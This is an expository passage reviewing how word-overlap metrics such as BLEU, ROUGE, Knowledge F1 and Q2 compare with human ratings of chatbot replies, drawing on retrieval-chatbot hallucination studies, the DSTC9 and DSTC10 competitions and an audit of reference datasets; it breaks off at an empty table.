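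The 2016 result doesn't settle how well overlap metrics measure factual accuracy. A factual question often has few correct answers, so a true reply may have to share a name or number with the reference reply. Overlap scores could therefore in principle track accuracy even if they don't track how reasonable a reply is.

### More reference replies and narrower tasks

Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better where good replies vary less, and they left open how much additional reference replies would help. Other researchers have since tested both ideas.

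Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to write four more reference replies for each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday conversations. They scored each chatbot reply against whichever of the five references it matched best. On 500 replies that people had rated, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the ratings rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five, and ROUGE-L's rose from 0.07 to 0.22. In one conversation, a restaurant guest asks for the check and the chatbot promises to bring it right away. People gave this reply a 5, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, which asks how everything was, and 0.33 with all five.

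The extra references also corrected the ranking of chatbots and people. With a single reference, three of the four chatbots had higher average BLEU-2 scores than people's own replies. With several references, people came first, at 0.16 against 0.11 for the best chatbot. But the benefit levelled off at roughly four to eight references, and a correlation of 0.21 is still too low for judging single replies. Results also vary between datasets. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023) tested replies that differ in meaning from the reference. BLEU-2 had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.27 on everyday conversations but −0.17 on conversations between people playing assigned characters.

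The evidence on narrow tasks is mixed. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017), Sharma, El Asri and colleagues studied programs that turn an instruction such as "inform, food = Chinese" into a sentence about restaurants. This task is close to translation because the instruction fixes the content. METEOR and ROUGE-L had Spearman correlations of about 0.3 with human ratings on both datasets. BLEU-4's correlation was −0.32 on the dataset with one reference per instruction and a statistically insignificant 0.11 on the dataset with two.

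The negative figure is probably weak evidence about BLEU. People gave most of the sentences the top score of 5, which left few differences to rank, and the Pearson correlation for the same metric and data was +0.46. Because the two measures of agreement have opposite signs, neither is a good basis for a conclusion. Sharma and colleagues recommend METEOR over BLEU for such tasks.

Evidence from modern chatbots, which write much longer answers, is more favourable to BLEU. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had other language models write the references and predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references, this was right in 74.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Two large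 models trained to predict human preferences did only slightly better than BLEU.

In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English, and the better answer scored higher partly because it shared the figure 6.1 (billion) with the reference. A long answer to a factual request has to include certain content, which may be why BLEU works better here than on tweets. But the references have to be good. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. They also found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can take many forms. They measured which answer users preferred, which is not always the more accurate one.

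### Ranking whole chatbots

A metric that fails on single replies might still rank whole chatbots correctly. BLEU's designers reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgement across five translation systems. Lowe and colleagues made the same comparison for four sources of Twitter replies (three programs and people) and found 0.31 for BLEU-2, 0.27 for ROUGE and −0.54 for BLEU-4. They conclude that the overlap metrics are "completely deficient". That is too strong, because a correlation across only four points must reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant, and these figures are compatible with almost any true correlation.

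Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, compared ten chatbots, made up of five models each tested with and without a persona. A persona is a few invented facts about the character the chatbot plays. Crowd workers chatted with a bot for at least ten messages and then rated seven statements from 0 to 100, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot stayed on topic. Each worker also talked to a deliberately bad bot that gave random, scrambled replies. Ji and colleagues discarded the ratings of workers who did not score this bot clearly lower than the other chatbots, which left 173 of 249 workers. When they repeated the experiment, the chatbots' overall scores correlated with the first set at 0.97.

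Chatbots that scored higher on the overlap metrics tended to get lower scores from people. The Pearson correlation with the human scores was −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR.

The comparison is not quite fair to the metrics, because people rated whole live conversations while the metrics scored replies to a fixed set of test conversations. A chatbot could do well at one and badly at the other. The ten chatbots also come in closely related pairs, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated chatbots would.

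Still, the negative sign has a plausible explanation. The chatbots that people rated highest picked their replies from existing sentences, while the lowest-rated ones composed theirs word by word. Gupta and colleagues warn that scoring against a single reference can favour generic replies made of common words, which the word-by-word models often produced. Averaging over more replies would not remove such a bias, because the bias pushes scores in the same direction every time.

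Averaging works much better when errors are closer to random. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants that talk with users, an AI judge agreed only moderately with people about the coherence of single dialogues (weighted kappa 0.51). But among pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly, it put 84.3% in the same order as people did.

### A personalized chatbot re-examined in 2026

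Researchers still use overlap scores to claim that one chatbot is better than another. A recent example is LAPDOG, a 2023 system that plays a character with a short persona and looks up stories to add detail. Its makers reported higher F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L scores than for a baseline without the stories. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, reran the published code and reproduced these small gains. ROUGE-L, for example, rose from 15.16 to 15.80 on a scale of 0 to 100.

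They also found that the code had damaged the conversations by dropping some lines and assigning others to the wrong speaker, so a reply could answer a missing question. Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on the intact conversations and drew 20 test dialogues at random. Two people and two AI models (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1) rated the replies from 1 to 5, with no indication of which system had produced them.

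| Measure, on intact conversations | Baseline | LAPDOG |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 17.23 | 18.06 |
| BLEU | 8.03 | 6.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 19.75 | 19.27 |
| Average human rating | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Average AI rating | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Neither the human nor the AI judges confirmed the reported improvement. Both groups rated LAPDOG slightly below the baseline, though the difference was not significant, and rated the original human replies much higher, at 3.85 and 4.08 respectively. These ratings don't cleanly contradict the metrics, because the gains on all three metrics came from the damaged conversations, which the judges never saw. On the intact conversations only F1 still favoured LAPDOG, so repairing the data undermined the claim as much as the judges' ratings did.

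The ratings of single replies are better evidence against the metrics. Over the 40 replies from the two systems, the Pearson correlation between the two people's ratings was 0.56. The correlations between their ratings and the overlap metrics ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, about as low as those Lowe and colleagues reported. Here too, nobody checked the replies against real-world facts. Under the instructions, replies were to be coherent and engaging, and to fit the conversation and the persona.

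Zhang and Traum recommend replacing overlap metrics with AI judges, whose ratings had correlations of 0.31 to 0.57 with those of two human raters. They describe human and AI ratings as statistically indistinguishable, but in one of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with one human rater significantly less than the other human did. The human ratings are also limited evidence, since they came only from a master's student and Traum, who knew what the study was meant to test.

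Other results suggest that an AI judge can assess some qualities better than others. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 50 samples of everyday conversation that people had also labelled. The correlation between its scores and the human labels was above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but about 0.35 for style and the intention behind a reply.

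## Checking a retrieval chatbot's replies against Wikipedia, 2021

In the Twitter and Ubuntu study, a false reply could earn a high rating if it sounded reasonable. Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, who published GPT-3's false biography of Kyunghyun Cho, instead had people check replies for factual errors. They wanted to know whether a chatbot makes fewer errors if it first looks things up in Wikipedia.

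The baseline was BART, a language model that replies using what it retains from its training text. In the retrieval versions, a search program first searches about 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia and picks a few that fit the conversation. BART then writes its reply using the conversation and these passages.

Most of the test conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 chats between crowd workers. One person in each pair could consult Wikipedia. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) explain in *KILT*, a set of tests for systems that draw on Wikipedia, that this person had to base each message on a particular sentence from a Wikipedia page. The dataset records that sentence, so researchers know which fact each human reply was meant to convey.

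### Knowledge F1 and Rare F1

In one conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, the first speaker calls him an all-time favourite and asks for the other's opinion. The human reply, which serves as the reference, is "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer". The reply from BART without retrieval also describes Henry as a great player, but adds that he "was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams." Henry was born in 1977 and played for France. The reply from one of the retrieval versions has the right year and describes Henry as the manager of the French club Monaco.

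The two replies have nearly the same ordinary F1, 0.37 for BART's and 0.36 for the retrieval version's. Five of the 17 words in BART's reply match the reference, but they are all common words ("he" twice, "is", "a" and "was").

Shuster and colleagues introduced Rare F1 to remove this kind of credit. It is F1 computed without the most frequent words, which together make up half of the text in the dataset's human messages. BART's reply about Henry then scores 0, while the other reply still gets credit for "French". But Rare F1 doesn't distinguish wrong details from right ones. If "the", "at" and "on" are the common words in the museum example, the false reply "the museum opens at ten on sunday" still scores 0.75.

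Their other score, Knowledge F1, uses the same formula as F1 but compares the chatbot's reply with the Wikipedia sentence that the human used, instead of the human's reply. Human replies often contain remarks that have nothing to do with the knowledge source. In a conversation about Elvis Presley, for instance, the human mentions a grandfather who heard Elvis sing live, and a chatbot that invented the same grandfather would get a higher F1.

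The table gives both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, for practice conversations on topics that also occur in the training data.

| Text scored | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The human reply itself | 100 | 35.9 |
| The Wikipedia sentence, copied verbatim | 35.9 | 100 |
| BART without retrieval | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| BART with five retrieved passages | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| BART with the human's own sentence | 39.1 | 61.2 |

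A chatbot that recited the right source sentence word for word would score 100 on Knowledge F1, however odd it sounded in conversation. People's own replies score 35.9, so a higher score isn't always better. BART scored 61.2 when given the source sentence the person had used, which suggests that it copied much more than people do. On a second dataset, of conversations about films, human replies score 5.2, lower than the 6.6 for BART without retrieval.

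Knowledge F1 also measures a reply's overlap only with the fact the human used, even though other facts may be suitable. On new topics, a standard version of the search program found the human's sentence among its top five passages only about a third of the time. In the other cases, BART could reply faithfully from a different passage and still get a low score. Knowledge F1 is therefore an indirect measure of whether a reply is grounded in what the chatbot read.

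### One hundred replies per model

For the human evaluation, Shuster and colleagues took 100 replies from each model, in conversations on topics absent from the training data. The judges were researchers from their own laboratory. For each reply, they saw the conversation, the human reply and the Wikipedia sentence behind it. They also saw the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the chatbot's reply. They answered four questions:

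- Does the reply make sense, both in the conversation and in itself?
- Is it engaging, and does it make you want to continue the conversation?
- Does it contain some correct information?
- Is some of it factually incorrect, or a mixture of ideas?

A yes to the last question counted as a hallucination, again meaning false content. One error was enough for a yes, even if the rest of the reply was correct. Judges could choose "unclear" if they couldn't decide whether a reply was knowledgeable or a hallucination.

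The Wikipedia text made it much easier to catch errors such as Henry's year of birth. But BART without retrieval had no passage to show, so the judges could probably tell which replies came from it. They were also colleagues of the people who built the retrieval versions, and may have known which result the team hoped for. The description of the study doesn't include how many people judged each reply or how well they agreed.

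The table shows the baseline and five of the eight retrieval versions. The versions differ in how they combine passages. RAG-Sequence writes a reply from each passage separately and then weighs the results, RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each word, and FiD-RAG uses all the passages together.

| Model | Passages | Makes sense | Engaging | Some correct information | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
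| BART without retrieval | 0 | 81.8% | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 80.2% | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 87.0% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 90.1% | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 87.6% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

The last two columns can add up to more than 100% because a reply can contain both correct information and an error. For RAG-Token with five passages they add up to 110%, so at least one reply in ten had both.

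Retrieval reduced hallucination from 68.2% of replies to 7.9% for the best version. With 100 replies per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 50 to 71 percentage points. Picking the best of eight versions slightly exaggerates the improvement, but even the worst version hallucinated in only 21.5% of replies. Bias among the judges could have widened the gap, but it is unlikely to explain one this large.

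Ordinary F1 barely reflected the improvement. On the full set of test conversations about new topics, it rose from 18.7 without retrieval to 20.4 for FiD-RAG, while Knowledge F1 rose from 15.0 to 27.8. BLEU-4 rose from 0.9 to 3.7, perhaps because replies that borrow from Wikipedia are more likely to share whole phrases. Across the models in the human study, Knowledge F1 correlated more strongly with hallucination rates (−0.95) than F1 did (−0.55).

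Shuster and colleagues then relied on Knowledge F1 where they had no human labels. They compared a small and a large version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, with the same kind of retrieval. The large version was better at predicting the next word and had almost the same F1, but its Knowledge F1 was lower (18.7 against 21.3 on new topics). They suggest that the large model relies on its fluency and uses the passages less. It might also just paraphrase them more, which would lower the score without making the replies less accurate, and judges would have to read the replies to find out.

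Answers to the question about engagement suggest that retrieval can make a chatbot less engaging. Shuster and colleagues report slight drops for some versions, which they attribute to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text, and they conclude that factuality does not seem to harm conversational ability. For FiD-RAG with five passages, the drop of 7.5 points could be due to chance. For RAG-Sequence, "slight" does not describe the drop well, since it was 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 26.

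### Five passages or twenty-five

Retrieving more passages gives a chatbot more information, but also more facts to mix up. Shuster and colleagues write that raising the number of passages from 5 to 25 improves RAG-Token's F1 but increases hallucination, and that FiD-RAG shows similar trends. They warn that "simply throwing lots of documents into a model" can do harm.

Two samples of 100 replies will usually have somewhat different error rates even if the models are equally accurate. For error rates p₁ and p₂ in samples of n₁ and n₂ replies, the standard error of the difference is

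SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

and the 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. For RAG-Token, hallucination rose from 17.0% to 21.5%:

SE = √(0.170 × 0.830/100 + 0.215 × 0.785/100) = 0.056

95% interval: 4.5 ± 10.9 points, or −6.4 to 15.4

For FiD-RAG, it rose from 7.9% to 19.8%:

SE = √(0.079 × 0.921/100 + 0.198 × 0.802/100) = 0.048

95% interval: 11.9 ± 9.4 points, or 2.5 to 21.3

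The interval for RAG-Token includes zero, so the human study doesn't show that the extra passages made this model less accurate, and they may even have helped. The interval for FiD-RAG excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase, although the true increase could be anywhere from small to very large. A study would need about 1,200 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as RAG-Token's.

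These calculations assume 100 verdicts per model. Most of the published percentages are not whole numbers, so the actual totals must have varied, perhaps because judges marked some replies as unclear. With 80 verdicts per model, the FiD-RAG difference would still be significant.

The formula also treats the two samples as independent. If both versions replied to the same conversations, comparing them conversation by conversation would be more sensitive, but the RAG-Token difference would still not be significant. In the most favourable case, the extra passages would have added about five errors and removed none. All five changes would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

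The automatic scores cover many more replies, so they suffer less from sampling error.

| Model and passages, new topics | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Token, 5 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| RAG-Token, 25 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| RAG-Token, 50 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
| FiD-RAG, 5 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| FiD-RAG, 25 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| FiD-RAG, 50 | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| FiD-RAG, 100 | 21.4 | 16.6 |

Knowledge F1 falls steadily for both models, which fits the idea that extra passages distract them. This partly supports the claim about RAG-Token, though a reply based on a different but equally good passage would also lower the score. The claim that F1 improves has less support. Between 5 and 25 passages, RAG-Token's F1 did not change on new topics and rose only from 22.5 to 22.6 on familiar ones. FiD-RAG's F1 rose on new topics but fell from 22.9 to 22.3 on familiar ones.

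### A true statement that became false

The printed replies show what the errors were like, which the hallucination rates do not. In a fluent sentence about Henry, BART gave a precise year and a specific national side, both wrong. Asked about a favourite Elvis song, it chose "Love Me Do", a 1962 Beatles song, and dated it to 1999. People who don't know the subject could easily believe such details, though these examples are hand-picked.

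In one example, FiD-RAG, the model type with the lowest hallucination rate, said of Henry, "He is the current manager of French club Monaco." Shuster and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this was no longer true when the paper appeared in 2021, but that it was true when their copy of Wikipedia was made.

Eurosport's *Monaco manager Thierry Henry sacked as Leonardo Jardim returns* (2019) reports that Henry took over on 13 October 2018 and that the club had announced his departure by 25 January 2019. But the paper names the copy of Wikipedia from Petroni and colleagues, who date it to 1 August 2019, half a year after Henry left.

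The team probably used an older copy of Wikipedia. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes one from 20 December 2018, divided into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. The passage count matches the 21 million in the 2021 paper, and the date falls within Henry's time at Monaco. If the team used this copy, the statement was true when the copy was made and became false about five weeks later.

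The reply would then be grounded but inaccurate. Judges were asked whether some of the reply was factually incorrect, but the question didn't specify a date. A judge who relied on the retrieved passage would accept the reply, while one who looked up Henry's current job would reject it. Their disagreement would lower kappa even though both had checked carefully. Knowledge F1 would not detect the error, because the word overlap between the reply and the stored sentence stays the same when the facts change.

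BART used the passage correctly, so a developer would need to give it a fresher source. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021) describes chatbots that search the internet, which did better than chatbots that don't in both automatic and human evaluations. But live search makes a test harder to repeat, because the same query may return different pages a month later. Researchers can at least record the dates of the source, the reply and the judges' check. A reader could then tell whether "current manager" was the model's mistake or an outdated fact.

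## Separate scores for accuracy and fit in two dialogue competitions

The judges of the Wikipedia chatbots saw the same source text while answering every question about a reply. The organizers of the ninth and tenth Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC9 and DSTC10) split the judging into two tasks. In one, crowd workers rated whether a reply agreed with the correct source. In the other, they rated whether it fitted the conversation, without seeing the source.

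Both competitions dealt with travellers' questions that a booking database can't answer, such as whether a hotel allows pets. The answers were in snippets, short question-and-answer pairs from FAQ pages. *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2021) describes the DSTC9 task. A system had to detect that a message needed a snippet, select the right one from about 12,000, and write a reply based on it. Twenty-four teams took part.

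### What each judge could see

Workers scored accuracy from 1 to 5 by comparing the reply with the correct snippet, even if the system had used a different one. Despite its name, this score measures groundedness. Workers scored appropriateness from 1 to 5 by how naturally the reply connected to the conversation, seeing only those two texts. Three workers judged each reply on each scale, and the organizers averaged their scores.

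*Learning to Retrieve Entity-Aware Knowledge and Generate Responses with Copy Mechanism* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) includes a reply that fits the conversation but is factually wrong. A user asks for written confirmation of a taxi booking. According to the snippet, the confirmation will arrive shortly by text message, but one version of the system replies that it will come by email. Only a judge with the snippet can see the mistake, so a judge scoring appropriateness could reasonably give the reply a 5.

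Suppose the system had instead replied, "Confirmations are sent shortly." This agrees with the snippet but does not tell the user whether the confirmation is in writing. A judge rating accuracy would find no error, but one rating appropriateness would notice that the question is unanswered. If judges gave only a single overall rating, this reply and the earlier one might both get a 3.

The accuracy and fit scores were not completely separate. Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* that the accuracy judges also saw the conversation. Some judges may therefore have marked down accurate replies that did not answer the question.

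### The DSTC9 ranking

The organizers picked the 12 teams with the best automatic scores as finalists and had people rate their replies. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Accuracy | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 4.59 | 4.45 |
| Team 19 (winner) | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Team 3 (second) | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Team 15 (fourth) | 4.38 | 4.28 |
| Team 13 (eighth) | 4.38 | 4.24 |
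| Team 21 (twelfth) | 4.11 | 4.16 |
| Organizers' baseline | 3.72 | 3.94 |

Some teams ranked much higher on one scale than on the other. Team 15 (Tan and colleagues) came second for accuracy but seventh for appropriateness, and Team 13 came third and eleventh. Tan and colleagues built their system to copy words from the snippet, which may have made its replies more accurate but less natural. But the scores are so close that a few hundredths of a point can change a team's rank by several places.

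The organizers also had workers compare the top two teams' replies directly. Team 19 came out ahead with both methods, but on different qualities. On the rating scales, its lead was statistically significant for appropriateness but not for accuracy. In the direct comparison, its replies were more accurate than the other team's and about equally appropriate.

Kim and colleagues computed Spearman correlations over the 12 finalists to find out which automatic scores predicted the human ranking. The average human score correlated at 0.86 with how often a system selected the right snippet, and at 0.65 with BLEU-1 against the reference reply. They call the first correlation "significantly stronger" and conclude that selection is the key step. That conclusion is plausible, since a reply based on the wrong snippet usually answers the wrong question. However, with only 12 systems, a gap this wide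 between two correlations would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Reference reply or snippet

DSTC10 repeated the task with spoken conversations. *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Team B10 ranked first on both human scales, although its BLEU-1 was the lowest of the eight finalists. Thulke and colleagues, whose own team came third, then compared the finalists' replies with the snippets instead of the reference replies. They did the same for DSTC9, where not every team had agreed to publish its replies, and their figures match a calculation over 11 of the 12 finalists. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores.

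| Automatic score | DSTC9 accuracy | DSTC9 appropriateness | DSTC10 accuracy | DSTC10 appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 against the reference reply | 0.64 | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| BLEU-1 against the snippet | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1 against the snippet (Knowledge F1) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Q2 (explained below) | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The two comparison texts differ most in DSTC10, where the reference replies were transcripts of speech. In one conversation, a user asked about parking at a hotel. The snippet was "Parking costs $25 per day." The human agent replied, "sure okay this hotel charges twenty five dollars per day". The next table shows how four possible replies would score, with "$25" counted as one word.

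| Reply | Right price | BLEU-1 against the reference | BLEU-1 against the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "parking costs $25 per day" | yes | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| "parking costs $35 per day" | no | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| "sure okay this hotel charges twenty five dollars per day" | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| "sure okay this hotel charges thirty five dollars per day" | no | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Changing the price moves either score by 0.2 at most, while changing the style moves it by at least 0.6. A team will do well against the snippet if it writes like the FAQ, and against the reference if it imitates speech. Team B10, which made no attempt to sound spoken, had a BLEU-1 of 16.2 against the references and 47.5 against the snippets, on a scale of 0 to 100. Thulke and colleagues' system, which they had adapted to spoken style, scored 40.1 against the references and 15.9 against the snippets.

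The crowd workers' preference for Team B10 matched the snippet scores but not the reference scores. This does not prove that the snippet scores measured accuracy, because Team B10 also selected the right snippet more often than any other team, and the workers may have just liked tidy written sentences. Thulke and colleagues themselves warn that snippet overlap favours systems that copy.

A snippet does have a clear advantage over a reference reply because it can't contain a mistake made in writing the reply. Tan and colleagues give an example in which the snippet lists a station's Sunday closing time as 22:55, but the human reference reply gives it as 11:55 PM. A system that reports the correct time would lose credit when scored against this reply.

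### Checking facts with questions

The parking example suggests using a metric that looks at the price and ignores the style. Q2, which Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, in *Q2*, designed for chatbots with a knowledge source, tries to do this in four steps:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each one, a language model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer.
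3. Another model answers the question from the knowledge source alone, or reports that the source has no answer.
4. The program compares the two answers. The question scores 1 if they are identical or if a third model judges that the source's answer implies the reply's. It scores 0 if they conflict or the source has no answer. In unclear cases, it gets the word-overlap F1 of the two answers.

The reply's score is the average over all questions. The program drops questions about "I" or "you", because opinions and small talk need no source. It also drops any question for which the model, answering from the reply, does not give the original phrase.

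In one of Honovich and colleagues' examples, a chatbot's reply describes giant pandas as "reliant on vulnerable species", but the source describes the panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species". An overlap metric would reward the reply because both texts contain the words "reliant", "vulnerable" and "species". Q2 detects the error by generating the question "What are they reliant on?" and comparing the answers, which are "vulnerable species" from the reply and "conservation" from the source.

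Q2 can also penalize a faithful reply. A chatbot correctly said that purple lies between red and blue, but added that purple was its favorite color. One of Q2's questions was "What is purple?", and the answer taken from the reply, "my favorite color", did not match the source.

Honovich and colleagues tested Q2 on replies that three of them had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. It classified 77% correctly and separated the two groups better than word overlap did. In both DSTC competitions, however, it correlated less strongly with human accuracy scores than snippet BLEU-1 did (0.55 against 0.80, and 0.79 against 0.88). With so few systems, the difference could be due to chance. Q2's own errors may also have hidden the small differences between DSTC finalists, which were mostly accurate, whereas Honovich and colleagues deliberately included many inconsistent replies in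 their test.

### How the detection step affects the correlations

The organizers lowered a system's official human scores when it failed to detect that a message needed a snippet, because there was then no reply to rate. They applied the same correction to the automatic scores for selection and writing.

Let N be the number of messages that needed a snippet, D the number that the system flagged, and T the number that it flagged correctly. Let A be the total score of its replies to those T messages. The organizers took the harmonic mean of A/D and A/N, which is

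2A / (D + N) = (A / T) × 2T / (D + N)

On the right, A/T is the average score per rated reply, and 2T/(D + N) is the system's F1 for detection. A system's overall human score is therefore its average rating multiplied by its detection F1, and its overall BLEU score is its average BLEU multiplied by the same F1. Because they share this factor, the two overall scores can correlate even if the average ratings and average BLEU are unrelated.

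In DSTC10, detection F1 alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with appropriateness, although it doesn't measure how a reply reads. Dividing the human scores by detection F1 lowers this correlation to 0.38. Applying the same division to the published results changes some of the other correlations considerably.

| Scores compared | Systems | As published | Without detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
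| DSTC9: snippet selection and average human score | 12 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DSTC9: reference BLEU-1 and average human score | 12 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| DSTC9: snippet BLEU-1 and accuracy | 6 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| DSTC10: reference BLEU-1 and accuracy | 8 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| DSTC10: snippet BLEU-1 and accuracy | 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The rows for snippet BLEU-1 cover only the leading finalists whose scores Thulke and colleagues printed, so their published correlations are lower than the 0.80 and 0.88 for the larger groups. Five or six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the drop in both competitions suggests that the high correlations for snippet overlap are partly due to detection.

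Selection's correlation with human scores stays at 0.86 while BLEU-1's falls to 0.22, and a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues were probably right that selection predicts human scores better, although their published figures did not establish it.

Dividing out detection F1 can favor systems that miss many questions, because the ones they miss may be the hardest, which would make their average over the rest too high. The winner of DSTC9 drops to fifth place on this measure, but that doesn't mean four other teams wrote better replies to the same questions.

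The correction also makes the DSTC10 judges' accuracy ratings look odd. Knover, one of the two baselines, had an official accuracy of 2.78, far below the 3.58 for human replies. But its detection F1 was only 0.77, so the replies that judges rated averaged 3.61, slightly above the human ones, even though Knover had selected the right snippet for only 64% of these questions.

The DSTC9 baseline selected the right snippet about equally often (66%), and its rated replies averaged 3.93, well below the human replies' 4.59. The DSTC9 workers evidently noticed wrong information. The DSTC10 workers may have checked less carefully, or marked down the human replies for their rambling spoken style. Either way, the DSTC10 accuracy scores are a doubtful standard for judging a metric.

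### Few systems with similar scores

With 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.65 is roughly 0.1 to 0.9. With eight systems, the interval for a correlation of −0.02 is about −0.7 to 0.7. The DSTC9 correlations of 0.64 for reference overlap and 0.80 for snippet overlap are therefore too close to show that either is better. Only DSTC10 shows a large difference, and that difference depends heavily on Team B10. Without that team, the correlation between reference BLEU-1 and accuracy rises from −0.02 to 0.46.

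The finalists' human scores were also close together, with only 0.05 points separating second place from eighth in DSTC9. A metric is unlikely to order such systems correctly. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found the same problem in text summarization. When two systems differed by less than half a point in ROUGE-1, a version of ROUGE that counts single words, the metric's ordering had almost no correlation with the human ordering. Recent papers reported an average improvement of half a point.

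A metric looks better when the systems differ more in quality. The DSTC9 baseline came last on both BLEU-1 and human scores. Adding it to the 12 finalists raises the Spearman correlation between the two from 0.65 to 0.73 and the Pearson correlation from 0.70 to 0.94. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) attributes this weakness of Pearson correlation to outlier systems with very high or low scores. In DSTC10, adding the two baselines raises the Spearman correlation between reference BLEU-1 and accuracy from −0.02 to 0.48. Part of that increase comes from the baselines' poor detection, but even without detection F1 the correlation is 0.35. BLEU-1 could therefore help to tell weak systems from good ones but still fail to rank the good ones.

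The organizers' method of choosing finalists may also have distorted the correlations. They ranked teams on 14 automatic measures, eight of which measured overlap with the reference replies. A team with low overlap could reach the final only if it did very well on detection and selection, as Team B10 did. Teams that did badly on everything were not rated by human judges. Among the finalists, low overlap could therefore occur alongside good selection and high human ratings, even if overlap and quality rise together across all teams that entered.

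The organizers could avoid several of these problems by analyzing individual replies. If three workers rated every finalist's reply to each of the 1,981 DSTC9 questions on both scales, they produced up to 140,000 ratings, but the published correlations use only 12 averages. Comparing replies to questions that every finalist detected would remove the effect of detection. It would also show whether snippet overlap can identify inaccurate replies.

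## Auditing the human-written replies used as references, 2022

Overlap metrics use the reference reply as a model answer, but one reference reply in DSTC9 gave the wrong closing time for a station. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) investigated how often people's replies go beyond their knowledge source. They audited three datasets that researchers widely use to train and test chatbots: Wizard of Wikipedia; CMU-DoG, which consists of conversations about films; and TopicalChat, whose writers received facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles.

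Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 replies from each dataset. They had trained by discussing the task with the researchers and writing out their reasons for 50 labels. Four crowd workers labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, which was the quickest to check because its snippets average 27 words, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and about 300 in TopicalChat.

### Five labels

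The judges compared each reply with the snippet that its writer had seen. The examples in the table are all from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Label | Meaning | Snippet | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The snippet supports everything | Dragons feature in the myths of many cultures | The writer isn't sure where dragons originated, but knows that they feature in myths around the world |
| Hallucinated | The snippet doesn't support the content | Time travel stories often involve changing history | The writer's favourite version of time travel is in a Harry Potter story |
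| Partly hallucinated | The snippet supports only part | Love covers many emotional and mental states | The writer agrees that romance is portrayed as impossible acts, then repeats the snippet |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | Hard rock is a loose subgenre of rock music | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but the reply doesn't fit the conversation | "Marketing is used to create, keep and satisfy the customer." | Someone who can't find a job asks what the writer does, and the writer defines marketing |

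### Experts and crowd workers

The table shows the linguists' results. The shares of generic replies come from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, a follow-up project.

| Label | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
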